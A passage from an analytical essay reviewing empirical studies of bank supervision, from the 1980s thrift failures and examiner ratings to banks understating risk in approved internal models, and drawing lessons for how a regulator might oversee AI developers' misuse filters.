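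By then, much of the damage had been done. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the fund that insured thrift deposits $5.4 billion. They call this estimate naive because it assumes the link between risky assets and failure was the same in the ninth district as in others. They also found that each failure in the ninth district cost the fund more than failures elsewhere, by about 30% of the failed thrift's assets, after adjusting for the thrift's finances and the local economy. Delay was part of the reason, since a failed thrift in the ninth district was about three times as likely as one elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before it failed.

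Texas and Louisiana depended on oil, and the falling oil price and a property boom and bust there could have produced the same pattern regardless of who was supervising. To test this, Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas, where oil averaged less than 2% of the economy, with neighbouring Missouri, which had similarly little oil but belonged to a different supervisory district. Arkansas thrifts still took on more risk. Leaving Texas out of the main comparison also made almost no difference to the results.

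The most persuasive check uses commercial banks, which operated in the same district and could make the same kinds of property loan but had different supervisors. The estimated effect for similar commercial banks was about a thousandth of the effect for thrifts, which suggests that the local economy did not cause the thrifts' behaviour. Something else could still have happened at that moment that affected only thrifts in that district. Kandrac and Schlusche looked for one such event, a sudden loss of capital that might have tempted weak thrifts to gamble, but strong and weak thrifts reacted alike. The evidence is very good for a study of a single episode.

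### Who left and who stayed

The thrift system divided supervision between examiners and supervisors. Examiners worked for regulators in Washington and mostly did rote checks of a thrift's accounts against the rules. They had no authority to judge what its loans were worth, ask for corrections or require it to set money aside for losses. Supervisors worked for the regional banks. They visited thrifts, assessed the loans and the managers, and could press the board of directors to make changes. The two groups communicated badly and were sometimes hostile to each other.

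The move to Dallas removed nearly all of the ninth district's supervisors. Losses among examiners were much smaller, so the district still had people checking accounts in 1984, although the disruption meant that they did fewer examinations. Because examinations fell too, the episode doesn't quite show that judgement restrained the thrifts and the checking of accounts did not. The supervisors who left also had both judgement and the power to demand changes, so nobody can tell which of the two had restrained the thrifts. But the episode is a bad sign for any AI regulator that plans to hire staff to compare developers' documents with a checklist and nobody to decide whether the answers are good enough.

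Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) quotes Kandrac and Schlusche's remark that many people considered the thrift supervisor that lost examiners "the most ineffectual supervisor in the United States". Its presence still made a large difference. Kandrac and Schlusche infer that modern bank supervisors should be expected to limit risk as well, which seems fair. The finding is less reassuring for an AI regulator, because the thrifts' main risk was so easy to see. A supervisor who knew little about finance could have noticed a mortgage lender putting its money into construction projects, but an AI developer's accounts don't show what share of dangerous requests its misuse filter has never been exposed to.

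### Hours, intervals and distance

Supervision rarely disappears, so the effects of smaller changes also matter. Hirtle and colleagues used the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, which date from 1913 and no longer match where large banks are. Each district's managers pay most attention to its largest banks. At the end of 2014, a bank with $20 billion in assets would have been the third largest in the St Louis district. It would have ranked far lower in the New York district, where the sixth to tenth largest banks averaged $291 billion.

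Hirtle and colleagues matched each bank that ranked roughly in the top five by size in its district with two banks in other districts that were similar in size, complexity, market share and type of business but ranked lower. The top-ranked banks received about twice as many hours of supervision. Their bad-loan ratios were 15% to 25% lower, with the largest gaps during downturns, and their earnings were steadier. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues also estimated that 20% more hours of supervision was associated with 9% to 10% lower earnings volatility. A bank would have needed extra capital worth about 1.5% to 2% of its assets to move as far from default.

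The result for earnings is more reliable than the one for bad loans. After Hirtle and colleagues adjusted for differences between districts, a gap in total bad loans as large as the one they found would appear by chance about one time in six if supervision had no effect. They also warn against concluding from the capital figure that a supervisor could add 20% more hours and let the bank hold less capital. The comparison excludes the very largest banks because no lower-ranked bank resembled them. The largest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets.

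In *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Rezende and Wu (2013) studied much smaller banks. A healthy bank can be examined every 18 months instead of every 12 only if its assets are below a limit, which rose from $100 million to $250 million in the 1990s and to $500 million in 2006. Healthy banks with $490 million and $510 million in assets are otherwise much alike, so any jump in performance at the limit probably comes from the difference in how often they are examined. Because the limit moved, Rezende and Wu could also check whether anything else about banks of a particular size explained the jump.

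Crossing the limit shortened the average gap between examinations by about 100 days. Rezende and Wu estimate that this cut bad loans by 0.64 percentage points, from an average of about 1% of all loans, and raised the annual return on shareholders' money by 1.68 points, from an average of about 12%. A fall of more than half in bad loans is surprisingly large for examinations only about three months closer together. The fall in the share of loans that banks wrote off is more plausible, at 0.09 points from an average of about 0.4%. Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, objected that the study covers small community banks and offers no general evidence about large ones.

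Researchers have also used distance to study the effects of supervisory attention. When a supervisory agency closes a local office, the staff who take over its banks have further to travel and know them less well. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied office openings and closures. According to a summary by Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), they found that banks further from their supervisor borrowed more relative to their capital and were more likely to fail. Hirtle and Kovner (2020) reviewed this and similar work in *Bank Supervision* and reported that closures generally led to more risk and lower profits. During the pandemic, examiners stopped visiting banks and worked remotely. In *The Effect of Off-Site Examination*, Shin found that banks far from a field office then moved into riskier assets, compared with nearby banks. Supervisors presumably knew more about the nearby banks from earlier contact,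 so they lost less information when the visits stopped.

An inspection can also change how a bank treats its existing customers. Hirtle and Kovner describe a study by Passalacqua and colleagues of unannounced inspections at small Italian banks. After an inspection, banks lent less, entirely because they cut lending to troubled firms. Total lending recovered over the following quarters as the banks moved credit to healthier borrowers. This suggests the banks had been propping up weak customers, perhaps to avoid admitting losses, and stopped when an inspector might see it.

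The more hours a supervisor spends on one firm, the fewer it has for others. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, the published version of their 2016 paper, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) applied their model to the Federal Reserve's records of supervisory hours to test whether it was allocating them well. They concluded that it could do better by moving hours between districts and towards riskier banks. By a rough calculation, increasing total hours would also have been worth the cost. Supervisory resources rose by about 50% after 2008, but too slowly to keep pace with the sudden growth in the size and risk of the supervised banks. AI developers can grow faster than banks, so a regulator that waits for a problem before hiring will probably fall behind too.

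Some of the evidence is unfavourable. Rezende and Wu quote the economist Ross Levine's conclusion, from comparisons between countries, that stronger official powers over banks make things worse in most countries and encourage corruption in lending. Levine makes an exception for countries with the very best political institutions. Such comparisons can mislead because troubled banking systems attract tougher supervision, and they measure legal powers rather than hours spent at a bank. Still, nearly all of the favourable studies come from the United States and western Europe, so a government with weaker institutions shouldn't assume that more supervision would have the same effect.

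Studies also disagree about the downsides of supervision. Hirtle and Kovner found little sign that supervision lowers banks' profits but mixed evidence on whether it reduces lending. When the euro area moved its large banks to a stricter common supervisor, for example, they became safer but, at least at first, lent less.

### What attention does at a bank

These studies vary how often supervisors come, how long they stay or how far they have to travel. None compares a supervisor who understands a bank's business with one who doesn't. Hirtle and colleagues say plainly that they do not observe the quality of supervision, and that their method sheds no light on which actions produce the results. In the terms of the deterrence condition, the studies raise or lower the chance of an inspection and leave the examiner's ability to detect a problem where it was. (Differences between individual examiners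 are a separate subject, with its own evidence.)

The emergency campaign of 1986 comes closest to separating knowledge of an industry from knowledge of a particular firm. The 250 visitors knew how thrifts worked and how they went wrong, but had no history with these particular thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche stress their "complete lack of soft information", meaning the knowledge of a firm and its managers that does not fit into a report. The visitors still halted the rise in risk. An AI regulator might therefore get good results from people who have tested other companies' filters, even if they have never seen the one they are assessing. The campaign provides no evidence that people who have never tested a filter would do as well.

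Researchers have several explanations for how supervisors' attention changes what a bank does. These explanations differ a great deal in how much the supervisor needs to understand.

The simplest explanation is that managers behave because they expect to be caught if they don't. The timing in the ninth district fits this well, since thrifts took more risk soon after their supervisors left and stopped increasing it when visiting supervisors came. But the visiting supervisors also issued many orders, so the thrifts may have stopped because of those. At the better-supervised banks in the study by Hirtle and colleagues, supervisors did not record significantly more findings or give significantly worse ratings. This is some evidence against formal orders as the explanation, but it is not decisive. Safer banks would normally receive fewer findings, so a similar number may mean that supervisors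 were stricter with them.

A supervisor who understands little can still deter a firm, but only until the firm realises how little the supervisor understands. A developer's engineers would learn from two or three inspections what the examiners ask about and what they never notice. After that, more visits would deter only the faults examiners can recognise. A regulator could delay this by bringing a different outside tester each time, so the developer cannot predict what the next one will try.

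Supervisors need to know more to correct a bank directly. To order a bank to write down a loan, for example, an official has to know that the loan is bad. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that US supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy and play an important part in making troubled banks admit their losses. Hirtle and colleagues found that closely supervised banks had lower rates of bad home, commercial property and business loans, but not of bad consumer loans. They suggest that lenders decide consumer loans largely by credit score, which leaves less room for a supervisor's insight, though they acknowledge that they may have grouped together different kinds of consumer loan, such as credit cards and car finance. If the credit-score explanation is right, some of the benefit of supervision comes from judgement about particular loans,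 which an uninformed supervisor would not provide.

Supervisors may also spread good practice, because they see inside many banks and banks rarely see inside each other. This would help explain the finding that more examinations raised profits. Sun (2014), discussing Rezende and Wu's work, pointed out that if examinations both reduce risk and raise returns, banks cannot have been making the best use of their opportunities beforehand. Fear of the examiner would make a bank safer but has no obvious reason to make it more profitable, whereas learning from the examiner might do both. Granja and Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator*, found a similar pattern after the United States abolished its thrift supervisor and stricter agencies took over. The affected banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%, especially where they had also changed their management practices.

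Passing on good practice takes less expertise than inventing it. Suppose one developer tests its filter in 40 languages and another tests only in English. An examiner who visits both could ask the second why it tests only in English, without being able to build either filter. It is harder to tell a good practice from a merely common one. If an examiner urges every developer to use the same flawed test, all their filters may end up with the same gap. There are also few frontier developers to compare, and each will object to a regulator sharing its methods with a competitor.

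The explanation that requires the least technical knowledge from supervisors is that their attention strengthens people inside the firm who already worry about risk. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that close supervision may help a bank's risk managers win arguments with colleagues who want quick profits. It may also push banks to invest in better data, because supervisors keep asking for figures. Both could happen at an AI developer. An engineer who wants to postpone a launch has a stronger case if an examiner is going to read the memo. And if the examiner asks what share of disguised requests gets past the filter, somebody at the firm has to measure it, even if the examiner couldn't have designed the test. The supervisor relies on the firm's own staff for technical knowledge and uses its power to make managers answer them.

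For a regulator with limited expertise, the most attractive explanation is that close supervision improves risk management throughout the bank, but the direct evidence for this is thin. Closely supervised banks had steadier earnings across several lines of business, which Hirtle and colleagues regard as consistent with that explanation. They also searched the banks' filings to shareholders for mentions of a risk committee or a chief risk officer, and found no significant difference between closely supervised banks and the others. This was a crude test, since a bank can appoint a chief risk officer and ignore the officer's advice.

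## Studies of individual examiners: information, judgement and ties to industry

If an examiner's rating only repeated what a bank's published accounts imply, a spreadsheet could replace the visit, and the examiner's understanding would hardly matter. Studies of supervisory hours cannot show whether examiners add information, because they don't measure what examiners learn. Other researchers have used confidential ratings, and some very old examination reports, to compare examiners' conclusions with those a formula would have produced from the figures.

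### What a rating adds to the figures

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, made this comparison for 25,245 examinations of 2,593 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 2005 and 2023. The Federal Reserve alone supervises these companies, and its examiners rated each from 1 (best) to 5. About 81% of the ratings were 1s or 2s.

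The researchers first fitted a formula that predicts each rating from the company's previous rating, size, capital, securities, loans and profits. In the basic version, a previous rating one grade worse adds 0.68 to the prediction, and a return on assets one percentage point lower adds 0.32. They added 23 more ratios for companies that file detailed reports, and five stock market measures for those with traded shares. They then calculated

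departure = actual rating − predicted rating, rounded to a whole grade

If the formula gives 2.3, which rounds to 2, and the examiner gives 3, the departure is +1, meaning the examiner was tougher than expected. If the formula gives 2.6 for an almost identical bank and the examiner again gives 3, the departure is zero. Departures averaged 0.219 grades, ignoring direction. Since they come in whole grades, examiners must have given exactly the predicted rating at least 78% of the time.

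Beyhaghi and colleagues say that the formula explains 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings, though the versions they describe in detail explain 68% to 73%. These figures measure how predictable ratings are, not how much of an examiner's work an outsider could do with public data. The formula uses the previous rating, which is confidential and contains whatever earlier examiners learned inside the company. Examiners also influence the accounts by making banks correct them.

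Departures were larger where examiners had more chance to learn private information. They were about 12% smaller when the examiner worked remotely, 15% smaller when the examiner's office was at least 50 miles away, and about 20% smaller when the company's shares were publicly traded. Visiting in person made the most difference at privately held companies, about which outsiders know least. Supervisors might have sent people to visit the companies they were already worried about, so the researchers also compared the same company under different examiners. The effect of distance remained, but the effect of visiting weakened, perhaps because few companies switched between visits and remote examinations.

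These findings are what we would expect if examiners learn things by visiting banks. But how far a rating departs from the formula doesn't show whether the examiner was right. An examiner who lives near a bank may know its managers better or may like them more, and either would move the rating away from the formula, as would a misleading first impression at a meeting.

A year after a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a company's assets were 5.9% smaller and its capital ratios were 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. Companies clearly take bad ratings seriously, but they would do that whether or not the examiner was right. After a rating one grade more lenient than predicted, bad loans were higher by 0.1% of assets, compared with an average of 1.3%. This is some evidence against the view that departures from predicted ratings mostly reflect private information. If examiners had been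 lenient because they had seen strengths that the accounts left out, bad loans should have been lower. Either these examiners were too lenient on average, or the companies treated a good rating as permission to take more risk.

### The same banks under different examiners

Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, put more emphasis on who the examiner is. They studied 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners, from 1998 to early 2020, at state-chartered banks whose examiners rotate. Within a given state and quarter, a bank gets its examiner roughly at random. So if one examiner keeps giving worse ratings than a formula predicts, the cause is probably the examiner and not the banks.

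Some examiners were consistently stricter or more lenient than others. In the researchers' simulations, a bank that would otherwise get a 2 has a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse because of the examiner assigned to it, and a 5.0% chance of getting a 1. A 3 counts as unsatisfactory and brings much stricter supervision. Beyhaghi and colleagues similarly found that an examiner who had rated other companies one grade tougher than predicted rated the next one about a quarter of a grade tougher.

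Agarwal and colleagues estimate that getting an examiner who was one grade tougher, by chance, raised a bank's main capital ratio by 1.8 percentage points within a year and cut its loan growth by 9.7 points. In states where ratings had been hard to predict, banks also held slightly more capital and lent less, apparently to protect themselves in case they got a tough examiner.

Much of the disagreement comes from how examiners combine the six CAMELS components into one overall rating. On average, management counts for 49%, asset quality for 15%, capital for 12% and earnings for 11%. A bank's figures predict its management rating poorly, so the component with the most weight is also one of the most subjective. The weights also vary, with management counting for 37% more in the toughest quarter of ratings than in the most lenient. Two examiners could therefore agree on all six components and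 still give different overall ratings. An AI regulator that asked its examiners to judge a developer's "safety culture" should expect the same problem.

Even so, the examiners' judgement was useful. When a rating was tougher than the formula predicted, the bank's existing loans tended to deteriorate over the next quarter. The actual ratings also predicted trouble better than a simple formula using only the bank's figures. Agarwal and colleagues chose not to test examiners against advanced machine learning, because progress in AI would soon have made the result obsolete. Their study therefore gives no reason to think examiners would beat a good current model.

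However, the examiners who used the most judgement, departing furthest from the formula, predicted no better than the others. The researchers also replaced the examiners' own weights with fixed ones, which cut management's share to 29%. The resulting ratings predicted loan problems slightly better than the real ones did. The real ratings were better at predicting the bank's next rating, but that is less impressive, because the next examiner knows the previous rating and may be influenced by it.

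Both research teams find that examiners add information and that some are persistently tougher than others, but they interpret departures differently. Beyhaghi and colleagues object to treating departures mainly as noise, because they grow when examiners have better access. Agarwal and colleagues count the part that depends on who the examiner is as noise, and they favour moderate limits on discretion.

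Agarwal and colleagues have the stronger evidence on accuracy, because they compare departures with what happened to loans the bank had already made. Their finding about the examiners who departed furthest is a good reason not to treat large departures as a sign of insight. Better access could still make departures more accurate. Testing this would require checking whether departures made after a visit predict loan losses better than those made remotely, and Beyhaghi and colleagues' main results do not include that comparison.

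The results on leniency also seem to conflict. Agarwal and colleagues' estimates imply that existing loans did better over the quarter after a lenient rating, but Beyhaghi and colleagues found more bad loans a year later. Both could be true if lenient examiners were right about the existing loans and the banks then made riskier new ones.

### Facts from the books and judgement about them

An examiner's private information includes facts that a clerk could copy from the bank's books and opinions that take skill to form. A regulator with limited expertise needs to know how useful the facts are by themselves. Calomiris and Carlson (2018) separated the facts from the opinions in *Bank Examiners' Information and Expertise*, using reports that US examiners wrote shortly before the banking panic of 1893.

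In 1892, 41 examiners covered nearly 3,800 national banks, more than 90 each, and an examination typically took two days. The government paid examiners by the number of banks they examined and left them to cover their own expenses, which rewarded speed over care.

Each report ended with an estimate of the bank's likely losses. Calomiris and Carlson divided this estimate into three parts for 205 banks in 37 cities. They could predict the first part from the bank's published balance sheet and the second from figures that appeared only in the examiner's report, such as the value of overdue loans. They attributed the rest to the examiner's judgement. All three parts helped to predict how banks fared during and after the panic, measured by survival, growth in retained profits, and the amount of property that banks had seized from borrowers who didn't repay.

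The result for the unpublished figures is encouraging for a regulator with few experts. Collecting such figures required the right to see the books but, as Calomiris and Carlson point out, not necessarily an expert. An AI regulator might benefit similarly from demanding the full log of a developer's filter tests, including those the developer left out of its report, though someone would still have to understand what the tests measured.

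The result for judgement suggests that expertise adds something more. The remainder was related to the examiners' written opinions, such as whether a bank's managers were "capable and prudent". But it is not a direct measure of skill, because it also contains every other influence on the examiner that the researchers could not measure, possibly including gossip from nearby banks. These examiners were also experienced. Someone who inspects 90 banks a year soon learns to recognise a bad one, but very few people have inspected that many misuse filters.

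Unlike modern examiners, those of 1892 estimated losses from a bank's figures in fairly uniform ways. Their recommendations also influenced banks, which were 23 percent more likely to skip a dividend when an examiner recommended doing so to cover bad loans.

### Recognising a failing bank and correcting its accounts

Predicting failure is a harder test than predicting a slight rise in bad loans. Correia and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 US bank examinations between 2000 and 2023, a period in which about 550 banks failed. They measured how often a prediction ranked a randomly chosen bank that later failed as riskier than a randomly chosen bank that didn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

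| How far ahead | Using supervisory ratings | Using published financial figures |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 96% | 94% |
| 2 to 3 years | 76% | 83% |
| 4 to 5 years | 66% | 78% |

These scores are for data that the researchers had not used to fit the predictions. The ratings are excellent in the final year, though only slightly better than the published figures. Further ahead they are clearly worse. One reason is that examiners recognised losses once they appeared but mostly did not mark banks down for the rapid loan growth that came before, even though the fastest-growing banks were the most likely to fail over the following five years. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may neglect such risks, or may find it too costly to restrain a bank that looks healthy. An AI regulator with the same weakness would recognise a bad filter only after people had started to misuse the model.

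Even with a score of 96%, the ratings may flag more banks that survive than banks that fail, because only about 0.3% of banks fail in a typical year. The ratings can identify about 75% of the banks that will fail within a year while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of the others. Among 10,000 banks, a supervisor using them would correctly flag about 22 of the 29 that were going to fail and might also flag nearly 100 that were not.

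Supervisors also usually decide when a bank fails. Of the 557 commercial banks that failed after 2000, all but 28 failed on a Friday, the day the deposit insurer prefers to close banks. A very bad rating in a bank's final year may partly reflect that supervisors were already considering closing it.

Banks often revise their financial reports just after an examination. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its capital downwards and a 2% chance of revising it upwards. Over their last five years, failing banks' capital fell by about 9% of assets, and revisions accounted for about 4 of those 9 points. Some banks may have already planned these corrections and waited for the examination to file them, but examiners caused at least some of the revisions. Revisions were more common after examinations led by federal officials than after those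 led by state officials, even when the schedule had fixed in advance which officials would lead.

These corrections could determine whether a bank stayed open. When a bank's tangible capital falls below 2% of its assets, the law classes it as critically undercapitalised, and officials start preparing to close or sell it. Correia and colleagues found banks that first reported capital just above 2%, then fell below it when they revised their reports. To bring about such a revision, an examiner had to recognise that the bank's loans were worth less than it claimed and have the authority to make the bank correct its report.

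### What stricter examiners changed

Researchers can also study strictness by comparing federal with state examiners. At state-chartered banks that are healthy and not too large, a federal agency and the state's own agency can take turns leading examinations, which occur every 12 or 18 months. The calendar determines whose turn it is, regardless of the bank's condition. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used this rotation to show that federal examiners give the same bank worse ratings than state examiners do.

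Correia and colleagues applied the idea to the financial crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, some banks had just had a state examination and were due a federal one, while others were due a state one. The two groups had similar ratings, size, profits and capital beforehand. Federal agencies also take over the examination of troubled banks, which would distort a simple comparison. The researchers therefore used the schedule to isolate federal examinations that happened only because it was the federal agency's turn. One early examination could matter for years, because overstretched supervisors kept returning to the banks they had already identified as troubled.

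| Outcome, 2008 to 2013 | Effect of stricter supervision | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory rating | 0.22 grades worse | 2.05 |
| Chance of failure | 3.2 points higher | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's collapse to failure, for banks that failed | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Cost to the deposit insurance fund, as a share of the failed bank's assets | 9 points lower | 22% |
| Growth in total lending | 5.8 points lower | 14% |

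Stricter examiners therefore caused more banks to be closed, and to be closed sooner. They also made banks pay lower dividends, which left more money to absorb losses and may help explain the lower cost to the insurance fund. The estimates for speed and cost rely on only 116 failures, and the cost estimate is only weakly significant. Lending fell under stricter examiners, but by 2018 there was no longer a clear difference. Nearly all of these banks were small community banks, and Correia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether supervisors closed too many or too few.

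It is also unclear whether the federal examiners knew more than the state examiners. They may have been better at spotting bad loans, or they may have seen the same loans and been less willing to give the bank the benefit of the doubt. If knowledge made the difference, an AI regulator should hire better engineers, but if willingness to act did, it might gain more by protecting its existing staff when they deliver bad news.

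### Hiring people from the industry

A regulator can acquire expertise most quickly by hiring people who have worked for the companies it supervises. They know how the work is done and where people cut corners, but they may also have friends at those companies and share their former colleagues' view of what is reasonable.

Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2023), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, studied this trade-off using the career histories of 185 executive directors at 13 national supervisors in ten European countries between 2002 and 2019. Of the newly appointed directors, 38.6% had worked in finance and 24.2% had been managers there. Banks whose supervisors had more former financiers on the board tended to have less regulatory capital and to grow faster, mainly before the European Central Bank took over supervision of the most important banks.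 Most of these estimates are imprecise. They are also correlations, so a country with a relaxed attitude to banks might both appoint more bankers as supervisors and accept lower capital.

Colonnello and colleagues also looked at bank share prices on the day each director was appointed. Prices fell by about 0.2% when the new director had no background in finance and did not change significantly when the director had one. Shares in a director's own former employer rose. They conclude that investors expected directors who had worked in finance to be friendlier to the banks, and that closeness to the industry explains the price reactions better than skill does.

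Their case against skill is weaker than their case for closeness. They reason that supervisors can recruit more talented people in recessions, when banks are less attractive employers, so if talent explained the price reactions, the reactions should have been more favourable in recessions. They were not, but this tests general talent rather than knowledge of how a bank works. Investors might also welcome a former banker because they expect fewer pointless demands. The results may not carry over to examiners, because directors set priorities and policy, whereas examiners go through the loan files.

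Other research on the movement of staff between supervisors and banks is more reassuring. Supervisors who hope for a job at a bank might go easy on banks, but they might instead try to become more expert, because banks pay for expertise. According to Colonnello and colleagues, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found support for the second explanation in the United States, and Shive and Forster (2016) found that bank chief executives who had worked in supervision were paid more and ran their banks more safely. These studies are evidence against the view that any exchange of staff corrupts supervision. They don't show that hiring from banks is harmless, because they concern people moving the other way. On a question closer to that one, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2019) found that US banks with connections to the boards of the regional Federal Reserve Banks held less capital than other banks.

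An AI regulator probably has to hire from AI developers, because few other people have built or tested the relevant systems. The clearest price reactions were at directors' former employers, so it would be sensible to keep recruits off work involving the company they came from. Requiring a gap of several years before they join would have a bigger drawback, because much of an engineer's knowledge might be out of date by the time their loyalties had weakened. Investors reacted more strongly to directors who had left finance recently, and Colonnello and colleagues infer that both skills and relationships fade with time.

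### The missing test of technical skill

None of these studies measures the effect of technical skill with strictness and access held constant. An examiner who visits a bank has better access than one who works remotely, but isn't necessarily more skilled. Federal examiners are stricter than state examiners, and they may also differ in training and resources. Agarwal and colleagues report that differences in examiners' experience contribute to disagreement over ratings, but disagreement alone doesn't show which examiner is right. Each examination has only one lead examiner, so their study can't compare two lead examiners' assessments of the same bank at the same time.

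An AI regulator could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. It could plant known faults in a copy of a misuse filter and give examiners with different backgrounds the same copy, documents and time. It would need to count both the faults each examiner found and how often each one condemned a part that worked, because an examiner who objected to everything would find every fault. A strict examiner would score high on both counts, while a skilled one would find more faults without condemning more of the working parts.

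## The record of supervisors approving banks' own risk models

Supervisors have been deciding for about thirty years whether banks may use internal models to set their capital, and researchers have been able to check how the approved models performed.

### How a bank's model sets its capital

Under the Basel agreements, the international standards for bank regulation, the basic minimum for a bank's capital, its owners' cushion against losses, is

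required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

Basel I, the 1988 agreement, put every asset into a broad group with a fixed weight. A €1 million company loan with a weight of 100% needed €80,000 of capital whether the company was solid or close to bankruptcy. This rewarded banks for picking the riskier borrowers in each group, because those borrowers paid more interest and their loans required no more capital.

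Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks estimate the risk of each loan themselves. In the simpler version, a bank estimates only the probability that the borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates the share of the loan it would lose in a default, the amount the borrower would owe at that point, and how long the loan has to run. A formula in the rules turns these estimates into a risk weight. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so slightly lowering a low estimate of default probability saves a comparatively large amount of capital.

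*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how German supervisors approved banks' own risk models. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data applied, but those banks made about half of the loans. Many banks that use this approach have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Each applicant divided its loans into portfolios, such as mortgages or loans to small firms, and gave the supervisor a timetable for moving them to the new approach within five years. Before moving a portfolio, the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk properly. Supervisors examined the models roughly in order of application and held back approval if the results were unsatisfactory or the bank had too little data. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if defaults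 did not match the estimates.

An AI regulator would be doing well to have a process as thorough as the one for approving banks' risk models, which includes a trial period, an examination before approval and yearly checks of the models' predictions against actual outcomes.

### What happened after approval

The queue for approval created a natural experiment. For several years, a bank's own estimates set the capital requirement for its approved portfolios, while a fixed weight applied to those still awaiting approval. The bank estimated default probabilities for both. A company that borrowed from two banks could therefore be in an approved portfolio at one and a waiting portfolio at the other. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default in the next year, but a low estimate reduced the capital requirement only at the bank whose portfolio had been approved.

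For the same company in the same year, default estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that were not, enough to reduce the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. In an earlier draft, Behn and colleagues (2015) reported that the estimates used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates, a large error given that the median estimate was 0.38%. By a rough calculation in the later version, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the approved portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

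At the same banks, estimates for portfolios still awaiting approval did not have the same downward bias. If the financial crisis had simply taken the banks by surprise, both sets of estimates should have been too low. The banks also charged higher interest rates on loans in the approved portfolios, so they seem to have known that these loans were risky. The result is more striking because banks had to seek approval first for the models that performed well and had enough data.

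Banks also underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it. Underreporting was greatest for companies with low estimated risk, where a given change in the estimate changes required capital the most. Banks short of capital reported lower estimates than other banks for the same company, as did banks whose loans made up a larger part of their business. The mismatch between capital and losses was more severe under the advanced version, which gives banks more discretion.

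Behn and colleagues do not think this was fraud. When an existing borrower's loan moved into an approved portfolio, the bank's estimate for that borrower did not change significantly. The problem was mostly in new lending. Banks underestimated defaults by more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it, and the difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A supervisor who approved a model on its past record was relying on results from a time when the bank had less reason to want low estimates. Similarly, a filter test that engineers designed for their own use may become less informative once the product's release depends on a good score.

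Studies of other countries and other kinds of risk have found similar results. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers, using large American loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of risk. Across whole portfolios, the difference in the estimated probability of default was as large as 1 percentage point, which could improve a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, counted the days on which a bank's trading losses exceeded the limit its model had predicted. An accurate model of the usual kind has about 0.6 such days per quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical-sized change), it had about 1.3 more such days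 in the following quarter. The models were therefore least reliable at banks with little capital, where supervisors most needed them to be accurate.

### Why supervisors could miss it

These studies measure what banks reported, so they don't show whether examiners noticed the problem. Some examiners may have seen it and let it pass. But it would have been hard to detect from one portfolio. Suppose a bank with 1,000 borrowers estimates that each has a 0.38% chance of default, when the true figure is 0.5%. It expects 3.8 defaults a year and gets 5 on average. Even if its estimate were right, the bank would have five or more defaults about one year in three. In practice the evidence is weaker still, because defaults cluster in recessions.

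The researchers found the bias without rebuilding any bank's model. They compared different banks' risk estimates for the same company, and compared each bank's estimates in its approved portfolios with those in portfolios still awaiting approval. Their main source was the credit register of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which has collected banks' risk estimates since 2008 as part of its supervisory work. Supervisors therefore had much of the data needed to spot the bias, but they approved portfolios one at a time.

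An AI regulator could make comparisons like these from the start. It could send the same set of dangerous requests to every developer's filter, or ask several developers to estimate the risk of the same system. European supervisors already have banks run their models on common benchmark portfolios, which makes unusual results easy to spot. A regulator could also compare what a developer reports with how it behaves, as Behn and colleagues did with interest rates. A developer that reports a negligible risk of misuse but refuses to promise its customers anything about that risk may not believe its own report. However, comparing developers with one another won't reveal a risk that they all underestimate by the same amount.

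### The European Central Bank's second look

The European Central Bank (ECB) began a much more intensive review of internal models in 2016, the largest project its supervisors had ever carried out. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, conducted with national supervisors. The investigations took place between 2017 and 2019, according to an ECB newsletter, and covered models banks were already using to set their capital.

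The investigators recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them serious. The table shows the main results for three types of model. The numbers of investigations come from the *TRIM Project Report* (2021), a digest by the consultancy Management Solutions.

| Type of model | Investigations | Share with at least one serious finding |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and small firms | 85 | 67% on the probability of default; 95% on the loss after default, where reviewed |
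| Loans to larger borrowers, few of whom default | 76 | 96% on the probability of default or the loss after it |
| Trading risk | 31 | About 60% on the main method for estimating losses |

The other eight investigations covered the risk that the other side of a financial contract fails to pay.

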